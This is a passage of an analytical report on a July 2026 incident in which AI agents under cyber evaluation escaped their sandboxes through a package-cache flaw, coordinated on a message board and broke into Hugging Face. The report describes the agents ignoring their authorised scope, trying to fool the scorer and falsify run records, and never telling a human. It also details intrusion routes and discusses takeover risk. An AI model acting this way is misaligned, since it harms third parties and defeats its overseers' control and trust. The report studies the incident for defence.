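The shared message board also weakened the outer boundary, because once one agent found a way out, the others could use it. If the runs had stayed separate, each agent would have had to find its own way out, and most would probably have failed or run out of budget. At 03:32 on 9 July an agent posted a way into the Modal customer's application, and the first code ran there five hours later.

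OpenAI may have replaced the shared login, which agents had abused, by switching on anonymous access to at least part of the Artifactory cache. The sandboxes still had to install packages after 6 July, and OpenAI does not explain how they identified themselves to the cache without the old login. It does say that parts of the cache were readable anonymously on 19 July. JFrog advises keeping anonymous access off, which is the default (ToolsLib, 2026). The setting may have made little difference, though, because JFrog later fixed a flaw that could give a stranger an anonymous user's token even with anonymous access off.

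### JFrog's response

In its first detailed statement, on 27 July, JFrog confirmed that OpenAI's models had found zero-days in self-hosted copies of Artifactory, which customers run on their own machines. It also confirmed that an attacker could use the flaws to gain unintended internet access. JFrog had already protected its cloud customers, but self-hosted customers had to install the new version themselves.

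JFrog published 13 advisories that day, nine for flaws fixed in the new release and four for flaws fixed in earlier ones. One of those four matches OpenAI's description of the flaw that gave agents administrator rights in June. According to noze, the official records credit OpenAI researchers with finding eight of the nine newly fixed flaws and Uri Katz of the security company Oligo with finding the other. OpenAI found some of those eight while reviewing the software after the incident, so the agents did not necessarily use all of them.

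On 5 August JFrog added that OpenAI had been running "a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event", and argued that speed of repair is now the leading factor in security. The timing is right only if counted from the outage of 4 July, since agents had held administrator rights from 26 June. Agents were also back on the internet on 8 July, after that quick repair. Fast repair limits how long a known flaw can be exploited, but a vendor can't repair a flaw that nobody has reported. In the same update, JFrog also advised customers to assume that agents will find and use any resource within reach, which fits the events better.

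JFrog announced more fixes in 25 advisories on 12 August, four on 25 August and one on 28 August. That brought the total to 43 in about a month, compared with 20 on its list for the period from December 2021 to January 2026. Much of the increase presumably comes from people and models looking harder for flaws that already existed, so it doesn't show that the software got worse.

The flaw of 28 August was the most serious. Under default settings, an attacker who could reach the server over the network might gain administrator rights without logging in. It affected versions newer than the July release, so customers who had installed every July fix were still exposed. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) cites reports that attackers were exploiting it and notes that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of known exploited flaws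 on 2 September.

### Bad luck or a weak design

OpenAI suggested in its early statements that the isolation design was sound and failed because of a zero-day. This is partly right. The outbound block worked against an agent with root access, and no patch for the zero-day was available for administrators to install.

The alternative explanation is that OpenAI's design relied on a single third-party product to help isolate the sandboxes. In noze's words, the package proxy became "the entire perimeter". On this view, the particular flaw matters little, because a large commercial product with many features will have others, and every sandbox could reach the proxy.

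The record supports the criticism of the design. By OpenAI's own account, agents exploited four previously unknown flaws in the cache between 26 June and 13 July: the one that gave them administrator rights, the one they used to escape, the one that let them plant a false image, and one on 13 July that let them run their own code on the server. Finding four in under three weeks suggests that this was more than bad luck, that the cache had many such flaws, and that agents this capable would keep finding more.

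Some of this was foreseeable from public information. JFrog's list already included a 2022 flaw that could let a low-privileged user run code on the server, a 2024 flaw that could give such a user administrator rights, and another from 2024 that could let an attacker corrupt the cache's contents. The agents' methods in June and July fell into the same broad classes. Attacks in May had also used request forgery in OpenAI's environment, although OpenAI may not have learned of them until later.

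In its August report, OpenAI conceded that barring direct internet access "proved insufficient" when agents can reach and exploit shared services, and called for several independent controls for each security goal. The company now bars high-risk jobs from reaching the internet, whether directly or through other systems.

The zero-day explains why the escape happened on 8 July and took the form it did. Without it, the agents would have had to find another flaw, which might have taken days or weeks. OpenAI could have used that time if it had been watching for a second attempt, but it believed it had fixed the problem on 6 July. A package cache of this kind is a normal and sensible choice for a company whose developers need packages, but this one served tens of thousands of agents that had been instructed to exploit software and had reduced cyber safeguards.

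## The outside systems reached: Modal's customer, Hugging Face and other accounts

On 9 July, the agents took over their first outside system, the Modal customer's CyberGym application. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the package cache handled only limited kinds of request, whereas the customer's container could run whole scripts and send requests that logged in to other services. The agents used the container as their base for the attack on Hugging Face.

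### The CyberGym application on Modal

The customer had published an endpoint (an address where software accepts requests) that required no login. Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, says in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* that anyone on the internet could have used it to run code in the customer's sandboxes. A CyberGym server presumably has to run input written to make a program fail, so leaving one open to strangers is riskier than leaving an ordinary web page open.

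The agents took most of a day to gain full use of the container. According to OpenAI, they could run commands as root three hours after their first code ran there, but only one command for each answer they submitted to the benchmark. By 20:16 UTC, two agents had an interactive session with root access. An agent had posted the way in on the message board that morning, along with a CyberGym API key, a kind of password for software. The key is hard to reconcile with an endpoint that required no login. It may have belonged to another part of the application, but OpenAI does not explain it.

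From the container, agents used exposed credentials to query other companies' services and forwarded traffic through short-lived tunnels. They posted results to public text-sharing sites and public Hugging Face repositories, where other agents could collect them.

Modal and OpenAI state that the agents did not compromise the platform beneath the customer's container. Some early coverage was less clear about this. *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (Nolan, 2026) opens by reporting that the agents "breached a second technology company", and only later quotes Bubna on the customer's security gap. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face edited its account to make clear that Modal's infrastructure had not been compromised. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agents reached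 Modal's other customers.

The customer's identity is less clear. At the end of July, Axios' *Scoop* cited an unnamed source who connected the application with CyberGym, and Modal declined to comment on the connection. OpenAI confirmed in August that the application ran CyberGym, but this doesn't show who operated it, because people other than a benchmark's designers might host a copy. Hugging Face has stated that ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in running OpenAI's test environment, but that environment is a different system from the one on Modal.

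The customer and OpenAI share responsibility for the takeover, but OpenAI bears more of it. The customer left the endpoint open, and a login requirement might have sent the agents elsewhere. But leaving it open did not give anyone permission to take over the container and attack a third company from it. OpenAI ran the agents, had switched off the filters that might have stopped them, and did not notice where they had gone.

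In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) asks why the US authorities are not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. He compares the case to the Morris worm, a self-spreading program that got out of hand in 1988, since both were experiments that escaped. The comparison is weaker on intent, because Robert Morris meant his worm to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside the test.

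### Four accounts, Organization 1 and public web services

On 28 July OpenAI updated its original announcement to say that the models had used exposed login credentials to get into four accounts on four publicly available services. Nolan reports that the models used one account as a relay and another to store data. They looked at the other two but did not use them in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had found no sign of wider effects on the four providers or on other people's accounts with them.

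The published record does not establish whether the Modal customer's account is one of the four. The agents used the customer's container as a relay, and OpenAI referred reporters who asked about Modal to the 28 July update, which both suggest that it is. But OpenAI said the models entered the four accounts with exposed credentials, and the Modal endpoint required none. The unexplained API key might resolve this discrepancy, though that is a guess.

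It is also unclear whether the count of four accounts includes any at Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote in its August report that agents had found working credentials for 14 Hugging Face users. The four may therefore exclude Hugging Face accounts, or OpenAI may have counted an account only if agents did more than find working credentials for it.

The storage account was probably a user's account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1, which hosts software files such as container images. Agents found the login for that account in a public archive of pasted text at 18:14 on 9 July and uploaded their first container image 45 minutes later. Until 13 July they used the account to store stolen credentials, responses from other services, and attack files aimed at Hugging Face and the package cache. The rigged image that agents got into the package cache came from this account. OpenAI found no evidence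 of harm to Organization 1's systems beyond the use of this account.

The agents did not have to break into the web-testing and screenshot services they reached through the cache, because both were public. A screenshot service visits a page in its own browser and returns a picture of it to the user. Agents combined the two services to fetch data from Hugging Face and read the answer off the picture. Their sandboxes did not have to contact Hugging Face directly, and the visits would have looked like ordinary use of a screenshot service. In one case the agents used a stolen Hugging Face production credential this way, so the credential probably passed through the systems of at least one more company.

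### From user credentials to production servers

Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 actions from the attack and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The actions run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July, two days before the agents got any data out of the company's servers, to 14:14 on 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number for each day.

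| Date | Actions recovered | Main developments |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Agents took over the Modal customer's container |
| 10 July | 1,135 | They found exposed credentials of Hugging Face users |
| 11 July | 7,677 | They extracted server data and ran code on production workers |
| 12 July | 3,892 | They reached further clusters and joined the company's private network |
| 13 July | 1,130 | They copied private source code, and Hugging Face cut them off |

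More than a quarter of the actions therefore came before the agents had extracted anything from Hugging Face's servers. The total is also incomplete, because Hugging Face rebuilt the sequence mainly from logs the agents left in the Modal customer's container, and agents also reached Hugging Face through the package cache and other relays. The first entries come six hours before the first code that OpenAI records in the container. They may be answers that agents submitted to the benchmark, since Hugging Face matched some of the actions to such submissions.

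The user credentials came from a public dataset on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, at 09:41 on 10 July an agent found 14 valid tokens with write access to the platform and posted them to the message board. Wijk and colleagues describe the same agent making the discovery at about the same time, but mention only two working credentials. Neither report explains the difference, though the outside investigators may have counted only the tokens that the agent tested first.

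For the rest of 10 July the agents made little progress. Some tried to open their own accounts, but OpenAI has seen no case where this worked. Others requested access to private datasets, and a few received it. Hugging Face rejected some agents as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server.

The agents got further early on 11 July by exploiting the way Hugging Face previews data. When a user uploads a dataset, processes called workers open it on Hugging Face's production servers so the website can show its contents. An agent uploaded a dataset that caused a worker to return files from the machine it was running on, and at 04:38 the worker returned credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. Within half an hour an agent had posted these to the message board. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 700 agents eventually took part in the attack, mainly in the hope of learning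 how the test would score them.

At 16:07 the same day, an agent exploited a second flaw in dataset processing and ran its own commands on a worker. Agents then installed a small program that fetched instructions from a public Hugging Face dataset and sent back the results, so they could control many workers without connecting to them directly. OpenAI puts the total at 41 workers.

That evening an agent moved from a worker to the machine hosting it and gained root access. Hugging Face runs its services on Kubernetes, which manages containers across groups of machines called clusters. Around midnight an agent used a stolen credential to list about 54 Kubernetes destinations and gained what OpenAI calls "administrator-equivalent, read-only inventory access" to one cluster. Early on 12 July agents started their own containers in two connected clusters, which showed that they could change Hugging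 Face's systems as well as read them.

OpenAI calculates that in this stage the agents took under 13 hours to get from one worker to administrative control across several clusters. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's timeline, gives 4 hours and 53 minutes from the first foothold to root access on cluster machines. Both figures can be right, since the second covers a smaller part of the intrusion. OpenAI claims root access on "at least one" machine, while Intelliway says "machines".

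On 12 July the agents collected credentials from workers in four cloud regions. These included logins for production databases, tokens for Hugging Face's internal messaging system, a private key for its code repositories and dozens of keys for other companies' services. They also had a key to Hugging Face's virtual private network, which lets approved machines connect as if they were inside the company. At 22:59 they used it to connect the Modal customer's container to Hugging Face's internal network. Access to the source code depended partly on being on that network, and within two hours the agents were copying it. According to OpenAI, they copied four private repositories in total.

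The internal research model carried out the main line of this attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol agents joined in at several points. One exploited the second dataset flaw again, on a different worker, and ran code there. It obtained temporary credentials for the machine, but Hugging Face's permissions blocked its attempts to read wider cluster information and secrets. Another copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one. A publicly released model with its filters off could evidently reuse a technique once a stronger or luckier agent had worked it out.

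Most of the 17,600 recovered actions failed. Forlini quotes Hugging Face's view that language-model agents let an attacker test more paths and replace failed ones faster. The high failure rate therefore offered Hugging Face little protection, and each failure gave its staff more evidence to sort through afterwards.

### What the agents took and what they left unaltered

Hugging Face concluded that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym or CyberGym. In the summary of its 27 July timeline, which Schneier reproduces, the company says that no other customer-facing models, datasets or packages were affected, and neither were Spaces, the small applications it hosts for users. The only customer records the agents read were operational data about search queries.

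OpenAI's later report describes some of this material. Agents downloaded a 16 MB private CyberGym archive, encrypted it, split it into five parts and placed the parts in a public Hugging Face dataset. They also took a 731 MB private CyberGym file from a user's account, using a login token they had forged with Hugging Face's signing material. They downloaded the file first to the Modal customer's container and later, through the package cache, to OpenAI's environment.

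A GPT-5.6 agent also read ten protected rows of a model evaluation dataset. OpenAI does not say whether the five datasets Hugging Face counted include this one or the one whose rows another agent made public. If either is missing, Hugging Face's count is slightly too low.

Hugging Face's users had more reason to worry about whether the agents had changed anything, because many developers download models and software from the site and run them. An attacker who tampered with popular files could therefore reach many other companies. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. The company had also checked its container images and published packages and found them clean.

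These assurances are narrower than they may sound. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that shipping no unauthorised package "doesn't mean 'no write access existed,'" and OpenAI's August report shows that it did. On 13 July agents modified a private source-code repository and opened a draft pull request, a proposal to merge a change into the main code. This triggered Hugging Face's automated build system, which ran a small program that made contact over the network. The proposal was closed and its branch deleted before anything reached production. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agent had described the change in innocuous and inaccurate terms.

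Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, was struck by the agents' caution. He told Forlini that every destructive command they sent to the company's cloud services was a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. He concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". His account is good evidence that the agents did not set out to destroy anything, but it covers only destructive cloud commands. The agents made real changes elsewhere when they started containers, joined the private network and edited source code. Hugging Face's customers avoided greater harm partly because the agents were looking for something else.

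The theft of credentials and source code was serious even though it included little customer data. Anyone who has production credentials can use them until the company replaces them, and some of the stolen credentials had passed through a message board, a stranger's account and public datasets. Hugging Face revoked the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution.

### How Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion

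Hugging Face found the intrusion without help from OpenAI. Its monitoring system uses language models to separate real signs of trouble from routine noise in security records. According to Hugging Face, the system flagged the compromise by connecting several such signs. The company's disclosure does not give the time of the first alert and dates the detection and response only to "earlier this week", meaning the week of 16 July.

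The attack fell mostly on a weekend, since 11 July was a Saturday. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The change suggests that an alert, or signals that could have triggered one, had gone unanswered over the weekend. Skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's estimate that the agents spent about two and a half days inside its infrastructure, which is roughly the time from the first disclosure of server data to the last recovered action.

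Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July. It fixed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised machines, revoked the stolen credentials and tightened the rules on what could run in its clusters. It also contacted Modal, and the agents lost the customer's container they had been using as a base. Some of the remaining agents found that their credentials no longer worked. One inferred from an error message that the service was probably overloaded and planned to wait until it recovered.

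By then the attack had shrunk for reasons unrelated to Hugging Face. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues identified as the main coordinators. The agents had not been discussing a shared deadline, so the investigators suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but they could not establish the cause.

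The containment mattered even though it came late. The smaller group of agents that survived the cut-off took some of the most damaging steps, joining the private network nearly a day later and then copying the source code. They still held working credentials when Hugging Face shut them out, and OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were involved. Without that intervention, the attack could well have continued until the last runs ended, and perhaps longer if new agents had found the credentials on the message board.

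Hugging Face brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement. Its 16 July description of the attacker was accurate, given that it had seen only its own side of the attack. It recognised an autonomous system working through many short-lived sandboxes, and thought it looked like a security research tool. It did not know which model the system used, and considered both a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed and an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

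### Why the forensic work needed an open-weight model

Hugging Face used language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, many of them encrypted or disguised, and find out what the agents had done. It says the models did in hours what would normally take days. Its staff first tried leading commercial models, but the requests included large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safety systems blocked them because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

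The 27 July timeline identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work", as Forlini reports. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, so the attack data and the live credentials it contained never left the company. With the model's help, the investigators deciphered most of the encrypted material.

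Hugging Face called this an asymmetry because the defenders' tools refused their requests, while no usage policy restrained the attacker. It said it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models, and advised other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident. The advice is sound for a company with Hugging Face's hardware and expertise, but many smaller companies would struggle to follow it.

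Wijk and colleagues ran into the same obstacle while working at OpenAI's offices. The company's cyber classifiers interfered with their analysis of the transcripts until OpenAI gave them access to GPT-5.6 Sol without the classifiers. They call this access crucial to their work. OpenAI could make that exception within days for researchers it had invited. Hugging Face would have needed similar access already in place on the weekend of 11 July, from a provider that had no way of knowing an attack was under way.

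## Why the agents abandoned their assigned tasks

Each agent that attacked Hugging Face had been assigned to exploit one known flaw in one program. OpenAI attributes the agents' departure from these tasks to a rare combination of circumstances. Some tasks were impossible, the models kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their goal. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. These causes are hard to separate because each increased the effect of the others.

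### Tasks with no solution

A task is impossible if nobody could take control of the target program through the assigned flaw. Many real flaws can only crash a program. ExploitGym's designers did not have a working exploit for every flaw, so they could not remove the impossible tasks in advance. Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation of the benchmark.

The agent that started the main message board had a task in which exploiting the flaw could not lead it to the flag, because the program discarded the output that the flaw affected. Once the agent concluded that the task was impossible, it asked other agents for ideas by leaving text in the package cache, which it had noticed it could do some hours earlier.

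According to *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, the benchmark's designers think 60 to 70 per cent of the tasks are solvable with the standard defences off. That leaves 30 to 40 per cent impossible, and more if OpenAI ran the test with the defences on. OpenAI instead counted the tasks that no model had ever answered correctly across many attempts in its internal evaluations, and found 198 of 898, or 22 per cent.

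The two numbers measure different things. A task that no model has solved may be very hard rather than impossible. But OpenAI's scorer in July accepted a correct flag whichever flaw the agent had used, so some of the 700 "solved" tasks may be impossible by the assigned route. That could explain why OpenAI's figure is lower than the designers'.

The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If that is a count of distinct tasks, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Part of the gap arises because an agent that solves its task stops once it submits the answer, while an agent with an impossible task keeps running and has longer to find the board. But in their written reasoning, agents also cited impossibility as a reason for cheating, so the extra time is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

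The subject of the tasks probably made the agents more likely to abandon them. As Wijk and colleagues point out, an agent stuck on a flaw in existing software will often think of downloading another version or looking up instructions online. In OpenAI's environment, pursuing either idea led agents to the package cache.

The broken tasks explain why so many agents needed another way to pass, but impossible tasks do not force a model to cheat, and the way agents chose depended on the model. In the May experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often decided that the target was not exploitable and finished early. In rarer cases, an agent reached the same conclusion and looked for a different flaw in the target, which broke the rules of the task on a much smaller scale. OpenAI is not the only tester to have set an impossible task by accident. Epoch AI mentions a case, highlighted by the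 UK's AI Security Institute, in which a model received an impossible cybersecurity challenge.

### Persistence and long runs

OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task and that they turned to forbidden methods more often as time went on. It also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to take part in the message board.

This is better evidence of a cause than the 93 per cent figure, because OpenAI, not the agents, set the budgets. But an agent with a large budget has more time both to stumble on the board and to run out of permitted ideas, and either could explain the result. To tell these explanations apart, OpenAI would have to compare agents at the same point in their runs, and it describes no such comparison. Closing the channel would remove much of the problem if agents mostly stumbled on the board, but if they ran out of permitted ideas,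 they would look for some other way out.

Large budgets also let projects outlast the agents that began them. About ten hours after the board started, a second agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished work. The second agent then became one of the main organisers and directed work that eventually involved hundreds of agents.

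### What training rewarded

After the incident, OpenAI searched the chains of thought from past training and evaluation runs, covering millions of attempts. It found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Agents mostly cheated by finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. In one run that fed into the internal research model, agents also probed the surrounding infrastructure more often as training went on.

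OpenAI gives two examples. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a flaw that gave it access to the hidden original, copied the answer, and received a reward. In the other, an agent had to make a post on a mock social media site show a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser had more privileges than it should have, and used them to change the time. OpenAI says the model received rewards in cases like this.

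The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly constant during the training run that OpenAI examined, but more serious cases, such as passing other agents data they were not supposed to have, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the habit grew out of legitimate training with its official collaboration tool, where working with others helped agents succeed. Agents that found stray notes in shared infrastructure, as they did in May, could infer that other agents were present and try to work with them too.

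This explanation is plausible, but how much of the behavior it accounts for is unknown. OpenAI reports trends within particular training runs, and it chose what to search for after it knew what the models had done. A stronger test would be to train a similar model without the rewarded cases and give it the same tasks. OpenAI also admits that acceptable and unacceptable shortcuts are hard to separate in training, because users often want the model to find a shortcut.

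The attackers split 95 to 5 between the research model and GPT-5.6 Sol. That ratio is little help in judging which model was more inclined to attack, because OpenAI has not published how many agents of each kind it launched. The transcripts give a small clue. A search for agents that had used the main board found 1,074 running the research model and 122 running Sol, so Sol accounted for about a tenth of the agents on the board but a twentieth of the attackers. Sol may have been less ready to join in, or its runs may have ended sooner.

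### How the message board worked as a group

In the first three hours, 53 agents posted nearly 1,200 messages on the main board. When one of them found the board, it wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board." Between 8 and 13 July, the roughly 1,200 agents on the board exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so even if the total was only 20,000, at most 6 per cent found the board. But when Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, they found that over 90 per cent took part, some only briefly. Most of these agents had come across the board while looking for a way around their task, so they were not typical. Even so, the figures suggest that OpenAI could have prevented much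 of the attack by keeping the agents apart.

Agents on the board soon gave themselves names, set up mailboxes, claimed ownership of jobs, and used agreed words to put a job on hold or veto it. The organiser with the large budget sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Nine of the 30 agents that investigators picked at random had at some point received work that could be traced to it. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, 19 agents began signing messages cryptographically to prove who had written them.

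The agents also took risks for one another. Some left scripts that would send information about the scorer to the board after their own runs ended, when they could no longer benefit from it. Others agreed to experiments that might crash their sandboxes. One volunteer announced such a test and never reported back, and within ten minutes other agents were warning everyone not to repeat it. Organisers looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and sometimes pressed them hard to go through with an experiment.

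Wijk and colleagues describe this as altruism towards peers. The word fits the agents that shared discoveries with no benefit to their own task, but it fits some of the sacrifices less well, because many of the volunteers believed that the scorer would fail them anyway. One still had a very large budget, but reasoned that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero" and that sacrifice was therefore rational. The agent that first proposed the scripts removed its own shortly before submitting, after deciding that the risk to its score outweighed what the others would learn.

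Training may explain much of this behavior, even if the agents had no concern for others. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why the agents treated requests on the board as instructions. The investigators did not have the remit to test this explanation.

The group achieved some things that a single agent probably could not have, such as learning part of the command that ran the scorer. It also wasted a lot of effort. Agents spread confident but wrong predictions about when their containers would restart, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan before going ahead. The main purpose of their largest projects was to find a general way to fool the scorer, but by 13 July they had not found one.

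### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

OpenAI first said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions to the test. Journalists repeated this, including Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI's August report still describes the agents as cheating by looking for solutions online. On the day that report came out, Wijk and colleagues published a different explanation, that most of the agents were trying to find out how the scorer worked. Platformer then corrected its earlier account.

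According to the new explanation, the agents worked out in the board's first hours how ExploitGym generated its flags, which let them calculate the correct flag for any task. This should have ended their search for answers, but they had read about the judge in the ExploitGym paper, and their instructions seemed to confirm that it would check their methods. They concluded that a calculated flag would be useless unless they could make it look as if they had captured it properly.

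The agents were wrong about OpenAI's scorer, which would apparently have passed any agent that submitted the calculated flag. Those that broke into Hugging Face for the scorer's secrets were therefore trying to get around a check that did not exist. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own runs, almost always to get past this imagined check and very rarely to deceive people.

Agents had been trying to fetch task material from Hugging Face since 8 July. They began searching for credentials on the morning of 9 July, when the board's founder found a restricted dataset there containing another model's attempts at CyberGym tasks and asked whether anyone had a login. The agents hoped that records of other runs would show how the scoring worked. Some also thought that Hugging Face might host part of the scorer or the target programs, but the investigators could not find out why they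 thought so.

To examine motives more closely, the investigators had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 attackers that joined in the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. An attacker could have more than one motive.

| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its code, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
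| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

When each attacker could be given only one main motive, about 60 per cent were labelled as targeting the scorer and about 30 per cent as targeting solutions or records. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully.

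The two explanations are therefore closer than they appear, since 89 of the 100 attackers were also looking for solutions or records. An agent might have wanted the record of another run for the solution it contained or for clues about scoring. A genuine solution would also have been useful to an agent whose task was possible, since it would have satisfied even a strict judge.

Still, the evidence favours Wijk and colleagues on the main motive, and not all of it depends on how an AI system labelled the transcripts. The agents could already calculate every flag two days before they broke into Hugging Face's servers, and many were sure that their own task had no legitimate solution to steal. OpenAI's explanation fits the first attempts of 8 July better.

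Many of the attackers had no clear plan. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers thought it might find old logs of its own task. It reasoned that even failed attempts might contain something new, and that it had enough budget to help the others.

If the agents had known how the scorer worked, they would probably have had less reason to attack Hugging Face. They might well have submitted the calculated flags instead, giving OpenAI false scores that looked like a great advance in hacking ability.

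### What the agents knew about the limits

The agents did not mistake the attack for part of the test. In a sample of transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found many statements by agents that the activity was unintended, and no case of an agent deciding that OpenAI wanted it to hack Hugging Face. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

Knowing this seldom changed what the agents did. The investigators describe one agent that noticed that another seemed to be using a Hugging Face account to upload malicious datasets, called this malicious activity, and declined to take part at all. A second agent chose not to use a stolen key that could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's machines, because of the ethical risk, but kept using other stolen credentials.

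In the clearest case of restraint, an agent found a login for an email account in the Modal customer's container and considered writing to a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset. It asked on the board for consent. Another agent, called 38148C, vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent obeyed. An agent with the same name had found the exposed Hugging Face credentials and later found the first way into the company's servers. The investigators say that a name on the board usually belonged to one agent throughout. If so, the agent that vetoed the email also helped to break into Hugging Face.

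No agent told a human what it had seen, and a search of the full set of transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and another noted that it had no user to notify. None of them looked for a way to make a report. Some took their concerns to the message board instead, as if the board had the authority to deal with them.

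One agent acknowledged in its reasoning that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, but it decided to continue because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. It wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

### Whether production safeguards would have prevented it

OpenAI argues that its products would have behaved very differently. Its main evidence is the test it built after the incident. In that test, the product's prompt and software could cut attacks on outside infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 compared with the short, generic prompts the company uses for research models.

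The result is encouraging, but OpenAI has published little about it. It calls the experiments preliminary and gives no starting rate or number of runs. One passage of its report refers to the ChatGPT software and another to Codex, its coding product, so it is unclear whether OpenAI ran one comparison or two. OpenAI also does not name the models it tested. It had stopped running the research model by 25 July, so the result may come from other models.

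It is also unclear whether the test included a message board. Most of the attackers in July joined an attack that other agents had already started, and a test of isolated agents would miss this. A model that rarely breaks into systems on its own might still do so after reading that hundreds of other agents are doing it.

With so many runs, even a real hundredfold reduction would leave seven of the 700 attackers. Seven could be enough to start an attack, because a single agent found the exposed Hugging Face credentials and the board made them available to everyone. But if only seven agents were involved, the board might never have grown, and the reduction in harm could then be larger than the test suggests.

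The test offers a clue about the cause. The July agents already had instructions to use only the assigned flaw, and according to *Brief notes*, the benchmark's standard prompt requires the same of the final exploit. But these instructions mainly tell the agent what will count as a pass, while OpenAI's Codex prompt also encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. If that wording accounts for much of the reduction, the models could follow such a limit when it was explicit but tended to ignore it when they had to infer it. The test cannot settle this because OpenAI changed the prompt and the surrounding software together.

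OpenAI also replayed some of the July runs through auto-review, the system in which a second model inspects risky commands. In preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. This shows that a reviewer could recognise the attack from its individual steps, but not that it would have stopped the attack, because the agents in a replay cannot react to being blocked. In July, they often reacted to automated checks by looking for a way around them. OpenAI gives no rate of false alarms, which would matter in this test because the permitted work is also hacking.

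The company's third claim is that its cyber classifiers would have flagged the high-risk work in these runs as unsafe. This is very likely true but of little use here, because the classifiers would also have blocked the test itself.

These experiments are somewhat reassuring for customers who use the products with the safeguards on, but less so for the research environment, where OpenAI had left the same safeguards out.

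### The dispute over the word "rogue"

The day after OpenAI's announcement, Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker, "It's not gone rogue." He thought the system had done what it was asked to do, and had cheated to do it. He was struck by how it combined several flaws and kept going into a live system, and he thought OpenAI had perhaps been slightly reckless in letting it get that far.

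In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted the word "rogue" if it meant that the model's behaviour went far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not if it meant that the model had developed malicious goals of its own. He also disagreed that the system had simply followed orders, because hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

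Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, was much more alarmed. In a post published after the investigation, she called the incident a major warning, and possibly the last clear one. Dwarkesh Patel titled the last part of his interview with her "The clearest warning shot we might ever get". Platformer reports that the scale of the attack, the number of message boards and the agents' sacrifices for the group had changed her understanding of the incident.

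Cotra compared the July incident with the cheating that AI companies had documented six months earlier, in which a single agent typically edited a test or read a file it was not supposed to see. In July, over a thousand agents worked together for days on projects that continued after many of them had stopped running. She wrote that, compared with the earlier cases, this felt more than halfway to an AI takeover that would begin inside an AI company. She expected that within about six months the leading agents would probably be able to sustain a hidden operation of their own in such a company. The July agents had made little effort to hide from people, and she thought they easily could have if they had aimed to deceive them.

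Woodward and Cotra are partly answering different questions. Woodward was describing what the system was trying to do, while Cotra is concerned with what similar systems might do next. The later evidence supports Woodward's description to some extent, since most of the agents' largest projects were aimed at passing the test, and the investigators report no sign of a wider goal such as harming people or escaping permanently.

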